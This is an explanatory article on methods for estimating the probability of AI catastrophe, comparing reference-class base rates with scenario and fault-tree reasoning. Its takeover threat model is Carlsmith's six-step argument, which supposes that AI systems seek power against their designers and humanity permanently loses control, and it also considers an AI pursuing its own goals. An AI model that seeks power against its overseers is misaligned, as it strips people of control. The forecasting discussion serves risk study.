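# Base rates and scenario lists in estimating the risk of AI catastrophe

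## Two ways to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe

An AI catastrophe is an event in which artificial intelligence causes harm on a very large scale. Researchers and forecasters give widely differing estimates of its probability. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 experts and generalist forecasters who disagreed about AI. According to *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)*, the worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the sceptical group at 0.12%.

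There are two main ways to estimate how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe this century. An existential catastrophe means human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. One method is to count how often comparable past cases led to disaster. The other is to list the ways a catastrophe could happen, give each a probability and combine them.

Forecasters can start from past events that resemble the arrival of very capable AI. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff compared the arrival of superhuman AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI with broad abilities) with the appearance of a more intelligent species, with earlier inventions that looked threatening, and with several other kinds of event. Freitas-Groff estimated how often extinction followed each kind of event. Averaging these estimates in different ways gave a chance of human extinction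 from AGI by 2070 of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6.

A forecaster can use scenarios to estimate the risk by listing the events that would lead to a catastrophe. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) lists six: (1) people become able to build AI systems that plan and act strategically; (2) they have strong incentives to do so; (3) systems that won't seek power against their designers' wishes prove much harder to build than superficially attractive ones that will; (4) some of those systems do seek power and cause serious damage; (5) the problem grows until humanity permanently loses control; and (6) this loss is an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith gave each step a probability, assuming the earlier ones had happened, and reached an overall estimate of about 5% by 2070. A year later, Carlsmith had raised the estimate to above 10%.

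Neither answer quite fits the question. Both stop at 2070, Freitas-Groff counts only extinction, and Carlsmith counts only catastrophes that come from power-seeking AI.

### What a probability refers to

Extinction is the easiest outcome to define. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines it as the state in which no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. Existential catastrophe is a wider category that also includes futures in which people survive, perhaps in comfort, but have permanently lost any say in the direction of their civilisation. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves considers equating existential catastrophe with human extinction but rejects that definition. On the wider definition, existential catastrophe is at least as probable as extinction over the same period.

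"Catastrophe" on its own is even less precise, because writers set different thresholds for it. *Extinction of the human species* lists several for a global catastrophe. One is 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, and another is the death of 10% of the world's population, which would now be more than 800 million people.

The choice of outcome has a large effect on the estimate. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey from May and June of that year, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The survey also asked about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the people alive within five years. Here the medians were far lower, and they moved with the date and with the pace of AI progress that the question assumed:

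| Assumed AI progress to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (AI is a capable assistant) | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid (AI matches or surpasses the best humans) | 1% | 5% | 10% |

A newspaper could accurately quote either 1% or 10% from this table as the experts' estimate of the risk.

Some survey questions set no time limit. In 2023, a survey asked AI researchers what probability they put on future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2% across 1,321 responses. Nobody can tell whether a researcher who answered 5% was thinking of the next thirty years or the next thousand. A minority of very high answers also pulls the mean above the median, so "the average researcher" could refer to either figure.

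The condition "if AI progress is rapid" makes the 10% in the table a conditional probability, that is, the probability of one thing on the assumption that another has happened. The usual notation is P(A | B), read as "the probability of A given B", and the definition is

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B).

Conditional estimates are easily mistaken for unconditional ones. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith, 2023) reports the views of a group of superforecasters, people with top records of accuracy in past forecasting tournaments. They gave a 40% chance that AGI arrives by 2070 and, if it does, a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200. Multiplying the two gives a 2.4% chance that AGI arrives by 2070 and such a catastrophe follows by 2200.

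All these probabilities are degrees of belief. They measure how confident a person is that something will happen, given what that person knows, from 0 (certain that it will not) to 1 (certain that it will). They cannot be observed frequencies, because nobody can rerun the century many times and count the catastrophes. A degree of belief may rest on a long record of accidents, on an argument about mechanisms or on very little, and a reader cannot tell which from the number alone. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* therefore argues that governments should not use such figures, on the grounds that a forecaster who has neither a comparable set of cases nor a trustworthy theory is only guessing. This objection does not rule out forecasting as an academic activity, but it means that readers need to know how a forecaster arrived at a number.

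### Where the two methods come from

Forecasters now use a distinction that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky drew in *Intuitive Prediction* (1977) between singular and distributional information. Singular information concerns the case at hand. For the sales of a new novel, it would include the author, style and plot. Distributional information concerns how similar cases turned out, such as the sales of other novels. Forecasters call the set of similar cases a reference class. An outcome's base rate is the share of those cases in which it occurred, so if 3 of 50 comparable novels sold out their first printing, the base rate is 6%.

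A base rate can serve as a "prior", the probability a person holds before taking in new evidence, but Kahneman and Tversky distinguished the two. A base rate is defined by the kind of data behind it, whereas a prior is defined by the order in which the information arrived.

Kahneman and Tversky argued that people rely on information about the particular case, which they called "singular information", even when it is thin. For example, a building will be ready on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes and the weather holds. Each mishap is unlikely, so a planner who considers them one at a time expects to finish on schedule. But if ten independent mishaps are possible, each with a 5% chance, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 40%. Kahneman and Tversky called the planner's way of thinking an "internal approach". They recommended an "external" one,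 which is to ask how long such projects usually last. A planner can answer that without guessing what will go wrong.

*Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) used the now-standard names for two ways of forecasting. An inside view is based on the details of the case, and an outside view is based on the record of similar cases. In the paper's best-known example, Kahneman led a team in Israel in the 1970s that was writing a school textbook on judgment and decision making. Each member privately estimated how long a finished draft would take, and the estimates ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared from the same point. The expert said that about 40% had never finished and that the others had needed between seven and ten years. The expert had already known this but had still given an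 estimate in line with everyone else's. The team took another eight years to finish the book.

Kahneman and Lovallo concluded that, when both views are applied with equal skill, the outside view is "much more likely to yield a realistic estimate". Freitas-Groff quotes this in support of trying the method on AI. In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, though, Kahneman says the close match between forecast and outcome in the story was "surely a fluke", and that the general argument for the outside view depends on a well-chosen reference class. Even then, the outside view provides a starting point, which the forecaster should adjust for whatever is special about the case.

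A base rate also requires a suitable reference class, which may not exist. Kahneman and Tversky accepted that some problems are close to unique, such as predicting the demand for nuclear energy in the year 2000 or the date of a cure for leukaemia. For these, an expert has little to go on besides information about the particular case. Whether AI is such a problem is disputed. Freitas-Groff thinks that superhuman AGI fits at least loosely into several classes with a known or bounded rate of disaster. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* takes the opposite position, arguing that animal extinctions and past industrial revolutions are uninformative about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Both positions allow that similarity is a matter of degree, but they differ on how much similarity a useful estimate requires.

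Writers sometimes stretch the term "outside view" to cover evidence other than counts of past cases. Carlsmith, for instance, applies it to the lower estimates of superforecasters and to the economic growth that financial markets seem to expect. Both may be good reasons to doubt one's own reasoning.

Scenario enumeration estimates the total risk of an event by listing specific ways it could happen and combining their probabilities. This method has a separate origin in engineering. In the early 1960s, Bell Telephone Laboratories engineers devised the fault tree to study the launch controls of the Minuteman missile. A fault tree is a diagram that works backwards from an unwanted event to the combinations of causes that would produce it. In 1975 the Reactor Safety Study, prepared for US nuclear regulators, combined fault trees with event trees to estimate the chance of serious accidents at nuclear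 power stations. An event tree works forwards from a starting fault through the successes and failures that could follow.

A scenario is a described course of events that ends in the outcome or avoids it. Scenario enumeration requires both a list of scenarios and a probability for each. Business and military planners often write scenarios only to prepare for several possible futures. Axios' *A new science of prediction* contrasts this practice with forecasting, which aims to attach probabilities to definite events. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise trace pathways from AI to disaster through misalignment, misuse, organisational failure and competition, but decline to turn them into a numerical probability of extinction.

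### Why the two methods should agree

The two methods are linked by a basic theorem, the law of total probability. Take a set of scenarios S<sub>1</sub>, S<sub>2</sub>, …, S<sub>n</sub> that covers every possibility, with no overlap between them. (One of them may be "something not on the list".) The probability of a catastrophe C is then

P(C) = P(C | S<sub>1</sub>) P(S<sub>1</sub>) + P(C | S<sub>2</sub>) P(S<sub>2</sub>) + … + P(C | S<sub>n</sub>) P(S<sub>n</sub>).

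In words: for each scenario, multiply its probability by the chance of catastrophe if it happens, and add up the results.

Invented figures for the building project show how this connects to base rates. In this example, materials arrived late for 20 of 100 similar buildings, and 18 of those 20 missed their completion date. Materials arrived on time for the other 80, and 24 of those missed theirs. A forecaster using the outside view counts 42 late buildings out of 100 and estimates a 42% chance of delay. A forecaster using scenarios calculates 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.18 + 0.24, which is also 42%. The two estimates must agree because both count the same 100 buildings.

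When both methods use the same information and every input is right, they give the same answer, so a gap between them means that at least one contains an error or lacks information. A planner who lists late materials but forgets every other cause of delay gets 18%, which is too low. A forecaster who takes the 42% from a record of garden sheds, when the project is a hospital, has used the wrong reference class. If the planner knows that all the materials are already on site, the right figure is 30%. The base rate of 42% is then the poorer estimate, even if it was counted correctly, because it leaves out what the planner knows.

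Asteroid impacts are one of the few existential risks for which both methods have fairly good inputs. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, from which they can extrapolate the frequency of large ones, and physical models indicate how large an impact would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. AI has no comparable record or theory, so a forecaster whose two estimates differ has a harder time finding out why.

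Estimates can differ by method even within a single group. The superforecasters who assessed Carlsmith's argument gave an overall probability of 1% that all six premises are true, but the product of their median probabilities for the separate premises is about 0.2%. For one consistent person, the two figures would be equal. Some of this fivefold difference may come from using medians, since the product of the group's medians need not equal the median of the forecasters' own products. Any remainder must come from forecasters whose probabilities for the premises do not match their overall probability.

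### Method and size are separate matters

Forecasting from past cases starts with an overall rate and adjusts it to the case at hand, while scenario enumeration builds the total from its parts. The choice of method need not determine whether the estimate is low or high, though the two can seem linked. Good forecasters typically start from a base rate, as Freitas-Groff notes, and superforecasters have generally given lower figures for AI than Carlsmith has. Low estimates can therefore seem to come from taking the outside view, and high ones from too much storytelling.

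Top-down estimates can be higher than bottom-up ones. Freitas-Groff's top-down range reaches 1 in 6, well above Carlsmith's original 5%, and the estimate rises as a forecaster gives more weight to what happened to other animals after humans appeared. The bottom-up figure of 0.2% is near the low end of that range. In the textbook project, the outside view was far more pessimistic than the inside view.

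The result of a scenario calculation depends partly on its form. A chain of steps that must all occur produces a small number unless every step is likely, because multiplying by another probability can't raise the total. A list of alternative routes to the same disaster can produce a large number even if each route is improbable, as with the ten mishaps on the building site. The result also depends on the inputs. Carlsmith's estimate more than doubled between April 2021 and May 2022, with the same six premises.

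## Estimating the risk from reference classes

To estimate a risk from past cases, a forecaster chooses reference classes, defines the outcome, counts how often it occurred and decides what to infer if it never did. The forecaster then converts the results to the same time period and combines them into one estimate. Freitas-Groff did all of this for AI in 2023 and published the calculations, so readers can see how each choice affected the estimate. Freitas-Groff knew of no earlier attempt and called this one rough.

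### Choosing the classes and the outcome

Freitas-Groff used six reference classes, the most influential of which is the appearance of a species much more intelligent than those around it. People who worry about AI often make this comparison informally, noting that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas. A more careful reason for the comparison is that most arguments that a superhuman AI would gather resources and protect itself are about intelligence in general, so they ought to hold for clever animals too.

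Known threats of human extinction, such as asteroids, exploding stars and engineered diseases, form another class. Scientists have estimated these risks using at least some data. Someone who has heard only a plausible argument that AI could kill everyone would see AI as one more such threat. The remaining classes are past inventions that might have looked dangerous or momentous when new; governments and corporations, which combine many minds and so can outthink any one person; harmful incidents involving existing AI systems; and defects in ordinary products such as cars, drugs and meat.

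Freitas-Groff estimates the risk of human extinction and the share of the resources now available to humans that AI would come to control. Extinction is narrower than existential catastrophe, while AI control of resources might be harmless, for example if an AI ran half the economy on people's behalf. Freitas-Groff expects the existential risk to lie between the two figures.

### Counting the cases

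Estimating a rate by counting involves a great deal of judgment, because the same extinctions produce different rates depending on the reference class. About half of all species of megafauna (very large animals, such as mammoths) died out soon after humans arrived. If the reference class is the arrival of humans, the rate of extinction is 50%. But humans are one of eight living species of great ape, and Freitas-Groff knew of no extinctions that the other seven had caused. If the class is the arrival of a great ape species, the average falls to 50% ÷ 8, or 6.25%. If it is the arrival of a primate species, of which there are about 450, the average is 0.11%.

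Other choices also change the estimate. Counting genera (groups of related species) raises the highest figure from 50% to 67%. Using mammals that people brought to islands as the reference class gives much lower figures. Each new predator raised a given bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points, and each new herbivore did not raise it.

The estimate from product defects depends on how bad a defect must be to count. Manufacturers or regulators recalled a part in 58.5% of American car models within fifty years of production. On the study's assumptions, the chance of dying from recalled meat is about 1 in 5 billion.

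The AI incidents are even harder to use. Freitas-Groff took them from a public database with entries going back to 1982. Probably fewer than ten of them, and at most a few dozen, involved deaths. To estimate the chance of an incident that kills eight billion people, a forecaster has to fit a curve to the death tolls and extrapolate. Normal curves gave a chance of practically zero. Pareto curves, which allow for rare but enormous events, gave up to about 1 in 10,000 a year. None of the curves passed a statistical test of fit, and Freitas-Groff considers this reference class uninformative about extinction.

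It is also unclear what should count as one "case" of AI. About 0.03% of AI companies founded since 1982 had reported a critical incident, compared with 11% of the major ones. Treating every company, patent or publication as a separate system with its own independent risk multiplied the estimate of extinction risk by ten to a hundred. Real systems share designs and safeguards, so their risks are not independent, but the estimate still depends heavily on whether the forecaster asks about one AI system or all of them.

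### When the outcome has never happened

No invention has wiped out humanity, so the observed rate is zero however many inventions the forecaster counts. But few people would conclude that the next dangerous invention carries no risk, just as a year without an accident doesn't show that a driver has no risk of one.

Statisticians usually handle this by starting with a prior for the unknown rate and updating it on the cases. A common choice is a Beta distribution. Roughly speaking, Beta(*a*, *b*) represents the beliefs of someone who has already seen *a* catastrophes and *b* safe cases, so it puts the chance of catastrophe in the next case at *a*/(*a* + *b*). After *n* real cases with no catastrophe, that chance becomes

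*a* / (*a* + *b* + *n*).

Freitas-Groff used the Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), which simplifies the formula to 0.5/(*n* + 1). Freitas-Groff took a list of historic inventions and counted as cases the 81 for which it was possible to tell a story ending in something like extinction. This gives an estimate of 0.5/82, or 0.61%. Counting distinct categories of invention instead leaves about nine cases and gives 5%. A third approach started from the share of today's emerging technologies that plausibly threaten extinction and worked out how many past inventions would have seemed as threatening. That came to about seven, which gives roughly 6%. The three calculations use the same history of technology, but the estimate varies tenfold depending on how a case is defined.

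The prior matters just as much. Pierre-Simon Laplace's older "rule of succession" uses a Beta(1, 1) prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After *n* safe cases it gives 1/(*n* + 2), nearly twice the Jeffreys figure when *n* is large. The table also includes a made-up prior for someone who starts out thinking that a threatening invention has only a 1% chance of causing extinction.

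| Prior | Before any cases | After 7 safe cases | After 81 safe cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace, Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 11% | 1.2% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 50% | 6.3% | 0.61% |
| Sceptical, Beta(0.01, 0.99) | 1% | 0.13% | 0.012% |

The rows differ because, with no catastrophes on record, the formula's numerator is just *a*, which comes entirely from the prior, and the real cases affect only the denominator. Once the outcome has occurred a few times, the choice of prior matters much less. For example, 3 catastrophes in 20 cases would give 16.7% under Jeffreys and 18.2% under Laplace. Freitas-Groff is therefore more confident in the estimated chance that a major invention will transform society, which some inventions have done, than in the estimated chance that it will cause extinction. Both standard priors also start from an even chance that each threatening invention kills everyone,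 which is very pessimistic. Freitas-Groff accepts that the extinction figures for this class are probably too high, since they ignore everything else known about human survival.

A forecaster can avoid choosing a prior by estimating only an upper limit on the rate. If each invention had a chance *p* of causing extinction, the chance of surviving *n* of them would be (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 1% gives a *p* of 5.5% for 81 inventions and about 48% for 7. At any higher rate, humanity would have had less than a 1% chance of surviving so far. The true rate could still be one in a million, but surviving seven inventions does not rule out a 40% chance that the eighth will cause extinction.

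All of these rules assume that each invention on the list carried the same unknown risk and that the next one does too. A forecaster who thinks superhuman AI differs in kind from dynamite has to defend the assumption of equal risk before using any of them.

### From separate rates to one estimate

Some rates are per year and others per event, so comparing them requires a common period. If an event has a constant annual chance *r* of happening, its chance of happening at least once in *T* years is 1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>*T*</sup>. One estimate in Freitas-Groff's collection puts the annual chance that bioterrorism kills eight billion people at 0.00112%, which comes to 0.056% over fifty years.

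New species do not fit this formula so easily, because humans took tens of thousands of years to spread over the world and a superhuman AI might act much faster. Freitas-Groff considered two possibilities. If AI moves at the pace of a biological species, its first fifty years produce nothing comparable. If progress depends on the amount of computation performed, fifty years are enough to match all of human history. Weighting the two equally, a choice no data support, cuts the average share of resources captured from 12% in the long run to 6% within fifty years.

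The fifty years start when superhuman AI appears, but the study describes its overall result as a chance "by 2070", which would fit only if superhuman AI had arrived around 2020. The figures are better read as conditional on its arrival. The later it arrives, the less time there is before 2070 for anything to go wrong.

The last step is to combine the classes. Freitas-Groff gave the most weight to new species, then to known extinction threats, and far less to the rest, and calculated two averages: the ordinary arithmetic mean and the geometric mean, which multiplies the odds together and takes a root. Suppose two equally weighted classes give 10% and 0.001%. Their arithmetic mean is about 5%. The odds are about 0.11 and 0.00001, and the square root of their product is about 0.001, so the geometric mean is about 0.1%. A high estimate dominates the arithmetic mean, whereas a very low one can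 greatly lower the geometric mean. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Freitas-Groff replaced zeros with the next lowest value.

These are the results for extinction within fifty years:

| Reference class | Lowest | Highest | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newly dominant species | 0 | 67% | 6.7% | 0.52% |
| Known extinction threats | 0 | 0.056% | 0.0054% | 0.00037% |
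| Past inventions | 0.61% | 6.3% | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| AI incidents | 0 | 0.10% | 0.072% | 0.14% |
| Product defects (any serious defect) | 1 in 5 billion | 58.5% | 2.3% | 0.065% |
| All classes, weighted | | | 3.75% | 0.032% |

For the resources that AI would control, the study gives:

| Reference class | Lowest | Highest | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newly dominant species (share captured) | 1 in 13 billion | 50% | 6.0% | 0.014% |
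| Governments and corporations (share controlled) | 4.7% | 50% | 20% | 29% |
| Past inventions (chance of transforming society) | 1.3% | 17.8% | 13.7% | 9.2% |
| Existing AI (forecast share of the economy) | 34% | 69% | 31% | 56% |
| All classes, weighted | | | 16% | 26% |

Different ways of interpreting and combining the classes give overall ranges of 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 for extinction and 5% to 60% for AI's control of resources. The estimates also depend on the period considered. The two means for extinction are about 0.007% and 1% over the first ten years, and about 0.13% and 5% over the whole life of the technology.

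The tables contain some mistakes. The geometric mean for AI incidents is above the highest value, and the arithmetic mean for AI's share of the economy is below the lowest, but an average cannot lie outside the range of the numbers that go into it. The highest value for AI incidents seems to be the ten-year figure, and the annual rate behind it comes to about 0.5% over fifty years. For new species, the detailed section gives an arithmetic mean of 8.2% instead of 6.7%. These mistakes matter little compared with the gap between the two overall means for extinction, which differ by a factor of more than 100 although they summarise the same evidence.

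A deeper problem with the resource figures is that they average different kinds of quantities, such as a share of land, a share of company assets and the probability that an invention transforms society. One entry for governments is the 99.9% of people who are citizens of some state, but a state does not control everything its citizens have. The comparison still supports the modest conclusion that newcomers in these classes have taken over resources far more often than they have wiped anyone out, a finding that surprised Freitas-Groff.

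### What humanity's survival can rule out

The list of inventions covers only a small part of the human past. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses the whole of it to set an upper bound on the risk from natural causes. Humanity's survival is evidence about all natural hazards at once, including any that scientists have yet to discover. If the paper had instead added up the risks from a list of hazards, nobody could be sure that the list was complete.

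The calculation is another way to estimate the risk of an event that has never happened, using years survived instead of separate cases. If the rate of extinction is a constant *μ* per year, the chance of surviving for *t* years is e<sup>−*μt*</sup>. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. At a rate of 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of lasting that long would be about one in a million, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000, the chance would be one in ten, so higher rates are unlikely but not absurd. If the record starts with the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, the one-in-ten limit falls to 1 in 870,000. These three limits correspond to extinction risks of roughly 0.7%, 0.1% and 0.01% per century.

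Limits on extinction risk based on how long humanity has survived apply only to dangers that have stayed the same or diminished over that time. Nuclear weapons have existed for about 80 years, so only those years count as evidence about them. The formula then gives an upper limit of about 2.9% a year, the rate at which humanity would have had a one-in-ten chance of surviving those 80 years. A yearly risk at that limit would make extinction nearly certain within a century. The formula gives no limit for superhuman AI, which has no record.

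*Extinction of the human species* reports a warning from the risk researcher Seth Baum that the natural limit leaves out how old hazards could interact with the weak points of modern civilisation. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accept that such interactions could matter. For example, a country might mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack, or travellers might spread a disease that would once have stayed local. The limit still helps to test such claims, because anyone who thinks a natural disease has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year must also think that modern conditions have made it at least 14 times more dangerous.

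The natural extinction rate is therefore only indirect evidence about the risk from AI. If extinction this century is at all likely, most of the risk must come from human activity, because natural risks are too small to account for it. But humanity's survival through 200,000 years without advanced technology does not show whether extinction is likely this century.

### Catastrophes that leave no observers

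Nobody can look back on a catastrophe that killed everyone. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that people who rely on observed frequencies will therefore systematically underestimate how often such catastrophes occur.

Suppose 1,000 civilisations on separate planets each develop ten dangerous technologies. If each technology has a 10% chance of killing everyone on its planet, about 350 civilisations survive all ten. If the chance is 1%, about 900 do. Historians in every surviving civilisation would count ten dangerous technologies and no extinctions. Using the Jeffreys prior, they would all estimate a 4.5% risk from the next technology, whether the true risk was 10% or 1%.

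Philosophers disagree about whether this makes the record misleading. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that it does not bias estimates from history. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculated how large the bias could be. They supposed that early humans had to pass some further step, such as developing language or science, before they could study their own past. If that step happens by chance at a constant rate, the effect is small. The limits on the extinction rate less than doubled even when they made the step extremely improbable.

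If the extinction rate is high, the few species that survive long enough to do science will mostly be those that developed it unusually fast, so their scientists will look back on a shorter past than human scientists do. Humanity's long record of survival is uninformative about the extinction rate only if an early start is next to impossible, for instance because science always takes close to 200,000 years to develop. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find that implausible. Some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

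Similar reasoning applies to inventions. The example of the planets covers only civilisations that have finished all ten, but people can count their past dangerous inventions at any time. If such inventions usually killed everyone, most people who ever counted them would find only one or two. Finding dozens is some evidence that the average risk has been low.

Another way around the problem is to use extinctions that people could have survived to observe, such as that of the mammoths. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues found that their limit was consistent with the extinction rates of other mammals, the lifespans of earlier human species and the 18 mass extinctions of the past 541 million years. For AI, observer selection seems to be a smaller problem than the choice of cases. Accounting for it less than doubled the limits in the model with a constant chance, whereas recounting the inventions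 changed that estimate tenfold.

### Reference class tennis

Any event belongs to many classes whose rates can differ widely, which philosophers call the reference class problem. Narrowing the class does not always help. Humans wiped out 62–80% of the megafauna in the Americas and Australia, where they arrived suddenly, but only 11–26% in Africa and Eurasia, where animals had lived alongside them or their ancestors for much longer. Freitas-Groff treats this as an analogy for a sudden jump in AI capabilities. But to decide which rate applies, a forecaster must first judge how suddenly AI itself will improve.

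Yudkowsky, in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, called arguing over which reference class to use "reference class tennis". One commenter had put self-improving AI in the class of beliefs that a new world is coming, which had supposedly never come true. The economist Robin Hanson had put it in the class of past jumps in the rate of growth, such as farming and industry, and projected that after the next jump the economy would double every week or two. Yudkowsky replied that, if forced to choose a class, he would pick one containing the origin of life and the beginning of human design, after which things did not go on much as before. The right class will be easy to name once the outcome is known, but beforehand each of them chose one that produced the forecast they already favoured.

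Yudkowsky accepts that base rates work well for some questions. In one experiment, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it. When asked about earlier essays, they said they usually finished one day before the deadline. The past essays are numerous and resemble the new one as closely as they resemble one another. Yudkowsky compares the new essay to another ball drawn from the same barrel.

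Freitas-Groff's classes fail that test. Supernovae, car recalls and the arrival of humans in Australia have little in common, and the classes' arithmetic means for extinction range from 0.005% to 6.7%. Even within the species class, the rate depends on whether humans are treated as a typical great ape or a typical primate. A forecaster can still learn something from these classes, but they lack the strong evidence that made the students' past record a better guide than their plans.

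The essay mainly criticizes how people use the phrase "outside view". They choose a reference class, announce its base rate, and imply that anyone who offers further reasons is giving in to bias or showing off. Experiments on homework do not justify dismissing further reasons about self-improving AI, because they tested nothing like it. Hanson objected in the comments that the growth projection was only one of many arguments, and that the debate had continued long afterwards. Yudkowsky agreed that Hanson did not usually try to cut off discussion, but stood by the complaint about that post.

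The complaint is a good objection to treating a base rate as conclusive, but not to calculating one. It is also unclear whether the alternative leads to a better probability. Yudkowsky preferred to reason about causes, but expected this to yield only weak and vague predictions. Hanson made the more useful point that the two views differ in degree, and that each side has to show that its general concepts, such as "growth jump" and "self-improving intelligence", are well grounded.

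### Whether AI has a reference class at all

Some writers think no reference class is worth using. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds no historical precedents or close analogies from which to infer the probability of an AI catastrophe, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) likewise contrasts AI with risks for which researchers have historical data. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the fullest version of the argument in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*.

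Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an estimate based on past cases is only as good as the similarity between the process that produced those cases and the one that will produce the next. For coin tosses, the match is nearly perfect. For car accidents, an insurer's estimate might vary by 20% with the choice of data, which is good enough to set a premium. Political events are harder to match to past cases. No country had left the euro by 2015, so a forecaster could have treated a Greek exit as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor think extinction from AI is far less similar to any past case than even these events are, so they reject past cases as evidence about the development of superintelligent AI or the loss of control over it. They accept that history offers qualitative lessons, but not numbers that could justify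 limiting what people may do.

The point about development is correct, but it matters little if readers treat Freitas-Groff's results as conditional on superhuman AI, since a forecaster can estimate the chance of its arrival separately. The point about control is more serious. Of the six classes, new species come closest to providing evidence about control, but they are a poor match because mammoths did not design the humans who displaced them, whereas people will at least try to design AI they can control. Freitas-Groff mentions that this could make the estimate too high, and that AI's possibly far greater intelligence could make it too low. Past cases do not show which matters more.

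Freitas-Groff defends reference classes as a starting point for discussion. Some classes are more plausible than others, so the choice is not arbitrary. The spread of rates suggests a reasonable range of estimates. A reader can also see which comparisons a high or low estimate depends on.

The most convincing argument for using reference classes is that they show what an estimate depends on. Of the cases here, only the megafauna that humans met suggest a chance of extinction of 50% or more, and using that rate means disregarding every other intelligent species. To get below 1 in 10,000, a forecaster has to treat superhuman AI much like an asteroid or a supernova. Those threats are accidental, and killing everyone by accident is difficult. An AI that pursued its own goals might do it more easily. Readers can ask anyone who gives either kind of estimate to defend the comparison behind it.

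The claim about a reasonable range is weaker, because the range depends on which classes the forecaster happened to think of. For example, the study has no class for other human species, although Snyder-Beattie and colleagues note that *Homo sapiens* probably drove some of them to extinction, and their situation was arguably closer to ours than a mammoth's was. The averages are weaker still, because one method of averaging gives 4% and another gives 0.03%, a difference that would lead many people to different decisions. The classes give some reason to doubt anyone who is nearly certain that superhuman AI would or would not cause extinction, but very little reason to prefer 3% to 0.3%.

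## Building the risk up from causal pathways

A forecaster can split the catastrophe into smaller events instead of looking for comparable past cases. These events, such as a developer building a dangerous system or the system's safeguards failing, may be easier to judge. The total risk depends on how likely each event is and on how the events combine. Engineers use fault trees and event trees to work out the combination, and a few researchers have applied both to AI.

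### How a fault tree works

*Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) advises analysts to work back one small step at a time from the unwanted event, which engineers call the top event. Suppose water flows from a source through valve A and then valve B to a receiver, and the top event is that no water arrives. Either valve B is blocking the flow or no water is reaching valve B. If no water is reaching valve B, either valve A is blocking it or the source is dry. An analyst who jumped to "no water is reaching valve B" would leave out a fault in valve B.

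Logic gates join each event to its causes. An OR gate means any one cause is enough, and an AND gate means all of them must occur. The tree for a dry receiver has OR gates, so any of three faults will produce the top event. The tree for water arriving when it should not has AND gates, because the source must be running and both valves must be open.

A minimal cut set is a set of basic causes that is sufficient for the top event, but would not be if any one of them were removed. The dry receiver has three minimal cut sets of one fault each, while the unwanted flow has a single set of three faults. A list of cut sets shows where a system is weakest, even if the probabilities are unknown.

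If the causes are independent, meaning that the occurrence of some does not change the probability of the others, the gates have simple formulas:

AND: P = p<sub>1</sub> × p<sub>2</sub> × … × p<sub>n</sub>

OR: P = 1 − (1 − p<sub>1</sub>)(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)…(1 − p<sub>n</sub>)

If every fault in the two water trees has a 10% chance of occurring, the receiver has a 27% chance of running dry and a 0.1% chance of getting unwanted water.

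In a larger tree, each gate's result becomes an input to the gate above it, up to the top event. This procedure gives the wrong answer when the same cause appears in two branches. Suppose two pumps have separate motors but share a power supply, and each motor and the power supply has a 10% chance of failing. Each pump then has a 19% chance of stopping. Multiplying 19% by 19% gives a 3.6% chance that both stop, but this treats one power cut as two unrelated ones. The minimal cut sets are a power failure alone and a failure of both motors, so the correct answer is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01, or 10.9%.

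An analyst also has to decide how much detail to include. A valve may have more than a hundred parts, and Stamatelatos and colleagues have seen more fault trees with too much detail than with too little. They recommend stopping at the level for which data exist, but with enough detail to reveal dependencies such as a shared power supply. The outer boundary of the analysis determines how comprehensive it is, as Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues explain in *Fault Tree Handbook* (1981), and any cause outside that boundary adds nothing to the calculated risk.

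### How an event tree works

An event tree runs in the other direction. Suppose it starts with a fire in a warehouse. The sprinklers put out 90% of such fires. When they fail, the fire brigade saves the building 70% of the time. The chance of losing the building is therefore 0.1 × 0.3, or 3%.

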